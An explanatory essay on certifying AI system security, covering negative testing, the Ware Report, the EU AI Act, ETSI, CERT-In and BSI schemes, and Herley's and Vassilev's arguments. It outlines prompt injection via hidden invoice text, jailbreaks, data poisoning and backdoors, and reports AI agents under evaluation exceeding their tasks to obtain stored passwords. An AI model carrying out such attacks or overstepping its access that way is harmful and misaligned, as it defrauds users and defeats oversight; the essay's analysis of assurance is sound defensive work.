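# Certifying the security of AI systems when testing is mainly negative

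## Safety certificates, security certificates and negative tests

A security certificate is a formal statement by an authorised body, based on evidence, that a product meets stated security requirements. The practice goes back to a 1970 study of military computers and later spread to bank cards, cash machines and firewalls. Regulators and standards bodies are now extending it to artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

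Much of the evidence behind a security certificate consists of attacks that testers tried without success. Buyers take the certificate as an assurance that attackers will fail, but the failed tests do not rule out that a better attack would succeed. For AI systems, it is therefore unclear how much assurance the tests give, whether certificates for separate parts cover the weaknesses of the whole system, and how far a certificate still applies after the maker updates the system.

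### Who issues a certificate, who pays and who relies on it

Conformity assessment checks a product against the requirements of a law or a standard. Makers carry out some assessments themselves. A third party carries out the others, usually an evaluation laboratory, which tests the product and reports to the body that grants the certificate. The certificate covers one target of evaluation, meaning the exact product, version and configuration that the laboratory examined.

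Suppose an insurer runs a claims assistant built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to read and produce text. The assistant reads customers' emails, looks up their policy records, and can send replies and small payments. The supplier could submit for certification the bare model, the model with its instructions and filters, or the entire service, including the mailbox and the link to the payment system. Each choice gives a different target of evaluation, and the one that is cheapest to certify excludes the payment system.

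Two long-established security certification schemes are FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic modules, and Common Criteria, a general scheme for information technology such as smart cards. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) points out that under both, the vendor chooses and pays the testing laboratory, which gives it a reason to prefer one that asks few questions. Governments know of this conflict of interest, and a public body licenses the laboratories, grants certificates based on their reports, and can withdraw the licence of a laboratory that does poor work. But Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, and laboratories with high standards complained of losing business.

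In *Standardisation and Certification of the 'Internet of Things'*, a 2017 study for the European Commission, Leverett, Clayton and Anderson also expect vendors to shop for the most lenient tester. Anderson had argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that insecurity is due at least as much to perverse incentives as to technical shortcomings. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer, is an author of all three papers, so they count more as one well-informed opinion than as three, though the vendors' incentive to seek lenient testers is hard to dispute.

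The people who rely on a certificate are often not the people who paid for it. Under the "Orange Book", the first American criteria for trusted computers, the National Security Agency tested products itself and was also responsible for protecting the classified information they would hold. In card payments, by contrast, banks, card schemes, vendors and customers share the responsibility. When a customer disputes a transaction, the bank may ask a court to accept certification as evidence in its favour, and Murdoch and colleagues report that banks frequently do not disclose the report behind the certificate. The court then cannot see what the laboratory left untested. This matters because researchers have broken certified payment devices. A policyholder whose records the claims assistant can open is in much the same position as the bank customer, because she depends on a certificate that the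 supplier bought and the insurer filed.

### Hazards that do not react and opponents who do

Safety concerns accidental harm, while security concerns deliberate harm. The two need different evidence, even though several European languages use one word for both (*Sicherheit* in German, *seguridad* in Spanish).

A crash test works by sampling. Engineers drive a car into a barrier at a few speeds and angles and learn something about collisions they did not stage, because real accidents do not shift towards the untested angles. An attacker, however, can study the product, learn or guess what the laboratory tested, and choose an input that it missed.

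A failure's rarity is also less reassuring in security than in safety. If one email in a million makes the claims assistant pay a false claim, ordinary customers will hardly ever send it, and a safety analyst could reasonably accept the risk. But a fraudster who discovers the wording will send it every day. Leverett and colleagues accordingly call forestalling malice "a much more complex task than making a car crashworthy".

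*Why Information Security is Hard* gives a numerical example of the attacker's advantage. The defender benefits from 10,000,000 hours of testing a year. After one year he has found 100,000 bugs and the attacker has found one, but the chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug is only 10%. These figures imply that the program has about a million bugs. After ten years the defender will have found that bug, but the attacker will have found nine more. This advantage depends on the program having many bugs and on different testers finding different ones. In a small program with a dozen bugs, the same defender would soon find them all. Experiments are needed to determine whether a language model is more like the small program or the large one.

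Safety and security often benefit from the same measures. A manufacturer that can update its cars' software over the internet can fix a vulnerability before thieves exploit it, and can repair a dangerous fault without the expense of a recall. Leverett and colleagues expect the approval of cars, and later of medical devices, to include such an update mechanism.

The same study describes a conflict in American electricity regulation. The North American Electric Reliability Council, the grid's regulator, required operators to have cybersecurity controls for critical assets. It counted as critical any plant with "black start" capacity, the ability to start up while the grid is down. Fossil-fuel plants generally have this capacity only if they keep auxiliary diesel generators. Operators could not pass the cost of the controls on to customers, and plant managers began removing the diesels to escape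 the rule. A measure against attackers thus made it harder to restart the grid after any blackout, whether or not an attacker had caused it. The pricing rule deserves much of the blame, because managers would have had little reason to remove the generators if operators could have recovered the cost.

### Positive and negative tests

A positive test passes when the system does something it should do. In a negative test, the tester looks for something that must not happen, and the test passes if they do not find it. *Requirements-driven Testing*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, recommends positive tests to verify that security controls meet their stated requirements, and negative tests to uncover unexpected flaws by misusing and abusing the product.

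A tester can use a positive test to check that the claims assistant finds the record for a given claim number. The requirement that it never reveal one customer's record to another needs a negative test. The tester writes, say, five hundred emails that try to extract a record, sees no leak, and marks the test as passed. But the requirement covers every email anyone could write, not only the five hundred tested.

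Security requirements mostly take this negative form because the purpose of security is to prevent violations. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, adopted a division of violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification, and unauthorised denial of use. A secure system has to prevent all of them. They called this "a negative kind of requirement" and noted that to prove a system meets it, one must demonstrate that one has anticipated every possible threat. Later authors argued formally that observation cannot establish security. Some security requirements are positive, such as asking for a password or recording each payment in a log. These are easy to certify, but Saltzer and Schroeder warned that concentrating narrowly on protection mechanisms may lead to false confidence in the system as a whole.

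A long record of trouble-free service does not show that a system is secure, because normal users do not try improper access paths and so do not notice a flaw that opens one. When Saltzer and Schroeder wrote, penetration exercises had been run on a large number of general-purpose systems, and the testers had found a way in every time. Saltzer and Schroeder advised keeping protection mechanisms small and simple enough to inspect line by line. Nobody can inspect a language model that way, since its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers. Its maker can instead assemble an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by test results and other evidence, that the system is acceptably safe or secure in a stated use.

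Evaluators also make the negative requirement more manageable by narrowing it with a threat model, a written set of assumptions about what attackers want, know and can do. For the claims assistant, it might assume that the attacker can send unlimited emails but has no access to the insurer's network. It should also state whether the attacker knows the defences, because an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the particular defence, can succeed where a set of older attacks fails. The residual risk is the chance of a successful attack that remains after the system has passed every test, and a list of passes does not by itself show how large that risk is.

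### Attacks on AI systems

An AI system is vulnerable to all the usual attacks on computers and to several that are specific to AI. An attacker can alter an input, such as a photograph of a dented car, so that the model misreads it, and the change is often too slight for a person to notice. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards should block. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the system reads, and the system follows them. For example, a repair invoice might contain a line in white type ordering immediate payment. An attacker who can add examples to the training data can poison the model before anyone installs it. This may create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is present. An attacker can also steal a model by copying its learned numbers, or by using a large collection of its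 answers to imitate its behaviour, and can then rehearse other attacks in private.

Negative tests are especially weak against a backdoor, since a tester who does not know the trigger can find it only by luck. For the claims assistant, prompt injection is probably the most troublesome attack. The assistant has to read what strangers send, and an attacker's instructions arrive through the same channel and in the same ordinary language as a customer's legitimate request.

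### The three certifications of the Ware Report

By 1967 the US Department of Defense and its contractors were buying computers that served many users at once, and protecting classified information in them had become a pressing concern. A task force led by Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation studied the problem. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), is known as the Ware Report. The task force called system certification "a new technical area" and concluded that existing technology could provide a secure system in a closed environment, where cleared users worked at protected terminals, but not in an open one that also admitted uncleared users at unprotected terminals. The claims assistant works in a very open environment, since anyone with an email account can write to it.

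The task force proposed three kinds of certification, and they match the three doubts about certificates for AI.

Design certification is a series of tests and inspections to establish that the hardware and software safeguards work as intended and together amount to acceptable controls. The task force wanted people from outside the design team to do this work and to make deliberate attempts at penetration. Murdoch and colleagues class the Orange Book, FIPS 140 and Common Criteria all as design certification. Such schemes can support the claim that a product can fulfil a particular security property, but not a general claim that it is secure. A laboratory that attacked the claims assistant on a test bench would be doing design certification.

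Installation certification covers whether the whole system is secure in use, and it takes place where the system will run. Inspectors check that the safeguards are present and working in the installed equipment and on its communication links, and examine the procedures and administration of the organisation in charge. At the insurer, they would ask who can raise the payment limit, which records the assistant's account can open, and whether anybody reads the log.

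They would also face the problem of composition, which is whether the security properties of parts still hold when the parts are combined into a system. The task force was not certain that tests could establish the integrity of the boundary between certified and uncertified portions of a system. Forty-two years later, Murdoch and colleagues still saw no general technique for reasoning about systems built from components of differing trustworthiness. A systemic vulnerability is a weakness that arises from the way parts interact, or one that many systems share because they share a part, as would happen if a dozen insurers built their assistants on the same model. Commercial incentives are another obstacle, because when a bug lies between two products, Leverett and colleagues note, each vendor naturally claims that it is the other's fault.

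Recertification is a renewed assessment after time has passed, or after the product or the threat has changed. The task force wanted it at intervals, after malfunctions, and after maintenance or modification, and it wanted every hardware or software change explicitly reported to the certifying authority. Murdoch and colleagues would also require recertification after advances in criminal capability, since a product can become insecure without being modified.

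Frequent updates strain this scheme. Leverett and colleagues warn that patching will leave regulators dealing with systems that keep changing. Each update that repairs the insurer's claims assistant also creates, strictly speaking, a version that no laboratory has examined. Until that version is certified, the insurer can run the old one, with its known weaknesses and a valid certificate, or the new one without a certificate.

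## What certification rules for AI accept as evidence of security

The insurer faces that choice only if a law or contract requires it to keep a valid certificate, and as of late 2026 few laws do. Existing rules differ on who assesses a system and whether anyone must try to attack it before it is certified. Most accept documents as the main evidence: a description of the safeguards, a risk assessment, and reports of the maker's own tests. Medical regulators already relied on documents when they first had to deal with attackers.

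### An infusion pump approved on paper

An infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Leverett and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed such devices into use after reviewing the maker's documents, without testing how they worked or how easily nurses could operate them. A security researcher later showed that an attacker could reach one model, the Hospira Symbiq, over wifi and change the dose, or use the pump to get into the hospital's network. A year later, in 2015, the FDA told hospitals to stop using the Symbiq.

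This was a strong reaction by the FDA's standards. Attacks had not yet killed anyone in a hospital, while accidents with pumps had killed many patients. Some versions of one pump used the keys 2 and 0 to raise and lower the dose, while others with the same model number used 5 and 0. Yet the FDA appears never to have recalled a pump for confusing controls. There is some reason for these priorities, since an attacker can reach many pumps at once and a keying error harms one patient. But the FDA did not apply that reasoning consistently. Researchers had found similar security flaws in at least 300 other devices, and it was unwilling to investigate how many more were vulnerable.

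The review could easily miss both faults because it did not require anyone to operate the pump or try to break into it. It also did not settle who was responsible for the network around the pump. Vendors argued that hospitals should block attacks at their firewalls, and hospitals wanted vendors to make the devices hackproof. The Mayo Clinic wrote its own security requirements, but few other hospitals had the resources to do so.

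Leverett and colleagues thought it "would be no bad thing" for every safety regulator to require an attack by an independent laboratory before approval, but they expected difficulties. A company's security staff usually know that a test is under way, which can skew the result, and the company can restrict the test until it no longer resembles a real attack. Red-team exercises avoid some of these problems because the testers do not warn the operations staff and may use deceptive phone calls and emails or break into the building.

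Red teams usually get in, and the companies they test tend not to publicise the results. If the flaw is in a product the company bought, the testers often advise the company to tell the vendor, but it declines. A few weeks later, the testers find the same flaw at another company. A rule that requires attack tests therefore needs a second rule about who receives the results.

### Three ways of joining safety and security

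A regulator can leave security to a separate certificate, write a security clause into its safety law, or make security a condition of permission to sell.

Separate certificates let specialists judge each subject, but the security specialists may view the threat too narrowly. When the British government decided in 2009 to install smart electricity meters, it planned to give every home a switch that could cut off the supply remotely. Critics asked in 2010 how the government would stop an opponent from using the switches, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, helped to redesign the meters' security. Leverett and colleagues infer from presentations by GCHQ officials that the agency concentrated on a hostile state that might bring down the grid, and gave much less attention to customers who might steal electricity or suppliers who might defraud them. The electricity regulator, however, was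 worried about fraud against customers. Leverett and colleagues therefore favour putting security expertise into the bodies that already regulate each industry.

The European Union's AI Act follows the second route, with a security clause inside a law that is largely about safety and fundamental rights.

UN Regulation No. 155, in force since 2021, makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval, the permission a car maker needs from an authority to sell a model. The maker first obtains a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, meaning its procedures for finding and handling threats over a vehicle's life. It then assesses the model's risks and tests whether its countermeasures work. The authority, or a technical service acting for it, tests a vehicle to check that the documented measures are present, focusing on the high risks. This check is mainly a positive test, so it provides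 little evidence of security against attacks that the maker did not foresee. The regulation's strength is its penalty, since a maker that fails cannot sell the model.

### The security clause in the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and biometric identification. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, July 2026) amended the Act to postpone these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. The legislators blamed delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national arrangements for conformity assessment.

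The security clause of the EU AI Act is Article 15, which requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life (European Commission, *Article 15*). Its fourth paragraph covers accidents, such as errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. The fifth requires a system to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the maker must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned model components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The list does not name prompt injection, though "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" is probably broad enough to include it.

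Resistance to attack is a negative requirement, and Article 15 of the EU AI Act narrows it only with the word "appropriate". The Article does not specify how skilled an attacker the system must withstand, or how many failed attacks are enough to show that it can. It instructs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, but does not mention cybersecurity there. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

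Other parts of the Act specify the evidence that providers of high-risk systems must produce. Providers must test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed in advance, and keep technical documentation with dated and signed test reports and a description of the cybersecurity measures. None of these requirements expressly obliges testers to attack the system. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns that article of the Act into yes-or-no checks. One check is whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness test reports, and a provider could truthfully answer yes even if the tests were poor.

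For most uses in Annex III, the maker carries out the conformity assessment itself. The maker of a biometric system can do so only if it has applied harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has recognised for the purpose. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an assessment organisation designated by a national authority. The notified body reviews the maker's quality management and examines the system, starting with the documentation, as the FDA did. It can demand further tests, and must run its own if the maker's do not satisfy it. A successful maker receives a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate".

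AI inside regulated products goes through the assessment that the product law already requires, and Article 15 of the AI Act becomes part of that assessment. The notified bodies for those products may also assess the AI requirements, and have 18 months to apply for designation under the Act. Many of them presumably know far more about medical devices or lifts than about attacks on models. Leverett and colleagues saw the same lack of cybersecurity expertise among safety regulators in 2017. Where the product law lets manufacturers assess their own products by applying harmonised standards, they can still do so, provided they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

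The Omnibus weakens one of the bad incentives in older schemes, where the vendor both chooses and pays its laboratory. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs a third-party assessment, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for that assessment. The Commission assigns the work to a notified body and can withdraw it at once if the body does it badly. The company still pays the body directly but does not choose it. This arrangement excludes AI in regulated products, so it will mostly apply to biometric systems.

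The same law contains a more precise negative requirement than the one in Article 15. It bans the sale of systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. For a system with another purpose, the ban applies only if such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification and the maker lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must account for foreseeable attempts to circumvent them. A tester can apply this requirement by trying the known jailbreaks, checking whether an ordinary user could repeat the result, and disregarding any output that nobody can reproduce.

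### Compliance by way of another certificate

A maker can also satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 with evidence produced for another law. Under Article 42 of the Act, a system with a certificate or statement of conformity from a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to comply, to the extent that the certificate or statement covers the requirements.

The Omnibus adds a similar rule for the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the cybersecurity of products with digital elements, such as routers and software. Under this rule, an AI system that meets the conditions also counts as compliant with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. One of the act's requirements is that products reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. A negative test can support a claim to meet this requirement better than a claim of security, because the requirement covers only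 known vulnerabilities. For most products, the manufacturer assesses the product's compliance itself and signs an EU declaration of conformity.

The European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble that this holds only to the extent that the declaration covers those requirements. This limit matters because a declaration about passwords, encryption and updates is not evidence about poisoned training data. But in many cases the maker will decide what the declaration covers, and no outside assessor will read it before the product goes on sale.

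### Whether anyone has to attack the system

The AI Act expressly requires adversarial testing for only one group of products, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (broadly, the most capable ones). Under Article 55, their makers must conduct and document the tests. These tests are meant to find large-scale dangers, so a model could pass them all and still reveal one customer's record to another after an insurer connects it to a mailbox.

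*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), from the European standards body ETSI, covers a much wider range of AI systems. It requires developers to test every model and system they release as part of a security assessment, and it requires organisations to test a system before deploying it. It only recommends that either use independent security testers, so a company can comply without letting an outsider attack its product. It also recommends, but does not require, that developers share their findings with the deploying organisation.

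Some of ETSI's requirements reflect the limits of testing. Developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, so ETSI requires them to record where public training data came from and how they used it. If someone later reports a poisoned source, developers with good records can tell whether the model was trained on it. ETSI also warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls, and it allows operators to weigh the cost of a control against their own tolerance for risk. For the claims assistant, the insurer would use its own tolerance for risk, even though the leaked record would be the policyholder's.

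The standard is voluntary, and ETSI does not present it as a way to satisfy Article 15. A companion document, TS 104 216, is meant to explain how to assess a system against the standard, but Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that it was still in development. Without an agreed procedure, two competent assessors could disagree about whether a system's maker had tested it enough.

India has gone further on attack testing, at least in its written guidance. On 4 November 2026 the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national cybersecurity agency, published guidelines for auditing the security of AI systems. A month earlier it had disclosed cases in which AI agents under evaluation exceeded their tasks and gained access to Indian systems. The Indian Express' *CERT-In sets six-hour reporting deadline for AI security incidents* describes one incident in which agents obtained passwords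 a company had stored in plain text.

CERT-In's guidelines sort AI systems into four tiers. According to Legal 500's *CERT-In’s AI Security Auditing Guidelines* (2026), the assessor scores eight factors from one to four, including the seriousness of possible harm, the system's autonomy, its exposure and whether the damage is reversible. The score reflects the risk before safeguards, so a list of filters does not by itself lower the tier. Missing information does not lower it either. Some features, such as privileged access to production systems or the lack of a reliable way to stop the system, can raise the tier regardless of the total score.

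Under CERT-In's guidelines, an organisation can check a low-risk AI system itself. A moderate-risk system needs an independent audit at least once a year by a CERT-In-approved organisation, and a high-risk system also needs security testing. Critical systems need continuous monitoring and a yearly red-team exercise, according to the Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework*. If the auditors find two or more critical problems, or give an unsatisfactory opinion, a new audit must follow within three months. Auditors also examine many documents. Aryan (2026), in *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms*, reports that companies must make training data, prompts and system changes traceable and open to independent verification.

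It is unclear who must follow CERT-In's new document, which gives no start date, penalties or legal basis. Mint's *Centre issues transparency, safety guidelines for AI* describes it as binding only on CERT-In's approved auditors. Legal 500 is more cautious, and points out that CERT-In's general audit guidelines of July 2025 cited a statute and bound both auditors and the organisations they audit, while the new document has no equivalent passage. The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva notes that the 2025 guidelines already included AI system audits and red-team assessments. An auditor could plausibly use the new document as the method for these audits, and an official quoted by Mint describes much the same use. In that case, a company would meet the red-team requirement in order to pass its audit, not because the law directly requires it.

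### Certificates for performance and for management

Commercial assessors offer another kind of evidence, which buyers can easily mistake for evidence of security. The British Standards Institution (BSI) announced three AI assessments on 14 October 2026, which Biometric Update describes in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. One follows the AI Act's procedure for biometric systems. BSI is not yet a notified body, so it can help a maker prepare for the legal assessment but cannot carry it out.

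Another BSI assessment tests finished applications built on language models, such as chatbots and summarising tools. It can measure whether answers are correct, factually consistent, relevant or toxic, and how good the summaries are. Testing the finished application is sensible because its behaviour depends on the company's own data, prompts and filters as well as on the model. But these tests mostly measure performance, so a chatbot could do well on all of them and still follow an instruction hidden in an invoice.

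BSI's third assessment examines how a maker identifies and controls the risks of a particular product. It draws on the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and on the international standard ISO/IEC 23894. Makers that pass receive a certificate, a technical report and the BSI Mark of Trust.

ISO/IEC 42001, for which BSI already offered certification, covers how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checks whether the organisation has AI policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems. This has some value for security, since a company without such procedures is less likely to repair a reported flaw. But the certificate does not cover any product, so a certified company can still release an insecure one. BSI cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders would trust AI tools more if an external organisation validated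 them. That added trust would be misplaced if the external organisation had validated only the company's management.

| Rule or scheme | Who assesses | Evidence of security | Is hostile testing compulsory? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The maker for most listed uses; a notified body for some biometric systems and products | Technical documentation, test reports, measures against listed attacks | Not expressly | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
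| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The maker, under the AI Office's supervision | Model evaluations | Yes | Yes |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The maker for most products | Declaration of conformity, with technical documentation | Security tests, but no set form of attack | Yes, mostly from December 2027 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | No assessor specified | Threat analysis, test results, records of data and changes | Security tests, but not by outsiders | No |
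| CERT-In guidelines | The organisation itself for low risk; approved auditors above that | Audit in nine areas; security testing for high risk | Yearly red-team exercise for critical systems | Unclear |
| BSI language model assessment | BSI | Mainly performance results | Not among the published measures | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | Management procedures | No | No |
| UN Regulation No. 155 | An approval authority or technical service | Certified management system, risk assessment, tests of countermeasures | Tests of countermeasures, method left open | Yes, where countries apply it |

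### The claims assistant under these rules

Suppose an EU insurer uses the assistant for motor claims. The insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for people's life and health insurance. An assistant that reads claim emails and sends small payments does neither, so it is probably not high-risk, and Article 15 would not apply. If the insurer extended it to setting health premiums, Article 15 would apply from December 2027, but the maker could still do the assessment itself. If the insurer added a tool that judged callers' emotions from their voices, the assistant would fall under the biometric rules and might need assessment by a notified body. The assistant's ability to send payments, which would matter most to a fraudster, affects neither whether Article 15 applies nor who does the assessment.

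The Cyber Resilience Act would probably apply if the supplier sold the assistant as software for the insurer to install. The supplier would then have to assess the product's cybersecurity risks, test it, and sign a declaration. A purely hosted service would probably fall outside the act. In 2017 Leverett and colleagues noted a similar boundary in the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive, which made makers of satellite navigation devices liable for harmful defects, but not providers of online maps. They feared that vendors would move safety-critical functions into the cloud to escape liability.

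The ETSI standard, EN 304 223, would produce the most useful file, if the supplier chose to follow it. The supplier would have to assess the risks of the model it bought and re-run evaluations on it, analyse the threats to the whole assistant, and test it before release. The insurer would have to run its own tests, keep logs, and make sure that the assistant had only the permissions it needed, so somebody would have to justify the payment link. If the supplier could not prevent prompt injection, it would have to tell the insurer, and the insurer would have to tell the users. That written admission could be more useful to a policyholder than a long list of failed attacks.

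If the insurer served Indian customers, the CERT-In guidelines would cover the assistant even though another company had supplied it. Anyone can email the assistant, it reads personal records, and it can send money without a human's approval, so it would score highly on several risk factors. It seems likely to be rated at least moderate risk, which would mean a yearly audit. An auditor might treat its access to policy records and payments as privileged access to production systems and move it up a tier or more. A yearly red-team exercise would be required only in the critical tier. The Hindustan Times reports that the guidelines name India's insurance regulator among their intended users but set no separate rules for insurance.

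In the European case, the supplier could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, good results from BSI and a complete file under EN 304 223 even if no outside tester had ever sent the assistant a fraudulent invoice.

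## What logic and computation say testing cannot show

Suppose the supplier of the claims assistant now hires an outside tester, who sends the assistant ten thousand fraudulent invoices and gets none of them paid. These failures do not prove that the assistant is secure, although one payment would have proved it insecure. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, turned this asymmetry into a short logical argument and drew a less familiar conclusion from it about the requirements that certifiers impose.

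### Why nobody can observe security

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, divides all possible systems into a set Y, containing those that will avoid bad outcomes, and its complement. Any outcome can count as bad, as long as people recognise it when it happens. A bad outcome proves that a system is outside Y, but a clean record cannot prove that a system is in Y, because membership depends on what happens in the future. Herley calls a set "untestable" if nobody can ever observe that something is a member of it, so Y is untestable.

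The argument applies only to claims about an open-ended future. If a certificate covered only the assistant's payments during 2027, the insurer could check in January 2028 whether any had been false. That would be too late to be of much use, and the insurer might miss fraud that had succeeded.

Changing the definition of security does not remove the problem. A certifier can observe that a system meets a list of security goals, which is roughly what most certificates cover, but an attacker may use a method that nobody listed. A stricter definition would call a system secure only if bad outcomes cannot happen, but nobody can observe that a system meets that standard.

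The asymmetry also applies outside security. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot recall David Hume's problem of induction, which is that however many white swans people have seen, the next one may be black. Likewise, an engineer cannot observe that a bridge will never fall. The asymmetry rules out certainty, but ten thousand failed attacks may still be strong evidence. How strong depends on statistics and on how real attackers choose their inputs.

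### Checklists that only grow

Herley's second conclusion is that no observation can refute a claim that a countermeasure is necessary. Such a claim means that every system in Y has the countermeasure. Refuting it would take a system in Y that lacks the countermeasure, but nobody can observe that a system belongs to Y. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble. This does not refute a rule that passwords need eight characters, because someone may still break into the account.

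A new attack can therefore add a requirement to a checklist, but no observation can prove that a requirement is unnecessary. The milder claim that a measure "improves security" is almost as hard to refute. If customers with and without the measure suffer equal harm, its supporters can reply that it is a second line of defence that has not yet been needed, that attackers currently prefer an easier route, or that the attack is too rare to show up in the figures. To detect an attack that hits one user in a million each year, a study would probably have to follow millions of users for several years.

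Rules that are each sensible can be impossible to follow together. Using a separate password for every account prevents a breach at one company from spreading to another. But Herley cites a calculation that a person with 100 accounts and a random 40-bit password for each would have to remember 4,525 random bits, which is like memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi.

Certifiers of AI systems are now writing lists of required security measures. After a published attack that used an invoice, a scheme might require a filter on all attachments. If the supplier later removed the system's link to payments, the filter might do little good, but no number of years without an attack would prove that. An official who deleted the requirement would risk being blamed for the next attack. The lists also don't rank the measures by importance. Herley cites a survey of 231 security experts who differed greatly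 over the importance of common advice, so a supplier that can afford only half the measures has little help in choosing which half.

Schemes can limit this growth by stating when a measure should make a visible difference. A scheme could require the attachment filter because it is supposed to halve the success rate of specified attacks, and drop it if a trial finds no effect. Certifiers can also test the assumption behind a rule. Herley and van Oorschot describe the long-standing rule that passwords must include digits and special characters. It assumed that users would respond by choosing nearly random strings, but later measurements found that they did not. This removes the original reason for the rule, though it does not prove that the rule is useless.

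### A theorem about guardrails

In June 2026, NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems* made a much stronger claim, announcing a proof that no finite set of guardrails (the rules and filters that block forbidden requests) is robust against every adversarial prompt. If the proof is right, any certificate of complete resistance to jailbreaks must be false, however good the tests were.

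Apostol Vassilev, a NIST scientist, released his proof as a preprint in December 2025 and published it in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that a finite set of mathematical rules always leaves some true statements unprovable, and Chaitin's later version deals with the length of computer programs.

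Vassilev begins with a policy and the set of prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". This set is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding a question about the weather and an instruction to ignore that question. He also assumes a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof.

He then chooses a number *n* and considers the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where *x* is a blocked prompt. If true, the statement limits how far *x* can be compressed. A short program can print the letter A a million times, but a program that prints a million random letters must be about as long as the letters. Only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many blocked prompts, the statement is true of infinitely many of them.

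Suppose the checker accepted a proof of this statement for some blocked prompt. A search program could then go through the blocked prompts and the possible proofs in order of length, stop at the first proof that the checker accepts, and output the prompt. The search program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number *n*, which takes only about 20 bits if *n* is a million. For a large enough *n*, the search program is shorter than *n*. But it would output a prompt that, according to the proof, no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker never accepts such a proof, even though the statement is true of infinitely many prompts.

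This shows that the checker misses some true statements. Vassilev concludes that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy", but this does not follow. The unprovable statement is about the shortest program that outputs a prompt, and a filter can block a prompt without any information about that program. The prompts in the proof are also, by definition, ones that the policy blocks.

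A system that refuses every prompt is a counterexample. The theorem applies to it because it blocks infinitely many prompts and some truths about their shortest programs are unprovable, yet no harmful prompt gets through. The same is true of a more useful system that accepts only a six-digit claim number and answers "open" or "closed". The supplier could check its answer to each of the million possible inputs.

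Vassilev mentions a more relevant statement, that a given prompt is unacceptable under the policy, but his proof does not show that any such statement is unprovable. Even if some harmful prompt could not be proved harmful, a filter that blocks every prompt not proved harmless would still block it.

Vassilev's second version of the theorem covers real systems, which can read only a limited amount of text at once. In one of the proof's two cases, short programs can output every blocked prompt, so the statement about program length is false and the checker is right to reject it. Because the number of prompts is finite, a table with the correct verdict for each one also exists in principle, although he notes that nobody has the resources to go through them all.

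His conclusion may still be true of current chatbots, but the evidence for it is successful attacks, not the theorem. NIST's advice to keep monitoring and updating AI systems does not depend on the theorem either.

### Policies that no filter can apply exactly

A system that refuses everything is secure but useless, so a result about the limits of filters has to take usefulness into account. The preprint *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) defines an exact filter as one that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. For a model that can produce any finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable, which means that some program always reaches the correct verdict on any output.

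If the policy is undecidable, a filter that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. Otherwise a programmer could list the finitely many mistakes, correct them, and have an exact filter.

A filter can always check whether text contains a phrase from a banned list, but Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) showed in *LLM Censorship* that a policy about meaning may be undecidable. If the policy forbids malware, for example, the filter has to work out from a program's code what the program will do. No method can do this correctly for all programs if some programs have the forbidden behaviour and others do not (Rice's theorem, 1953).

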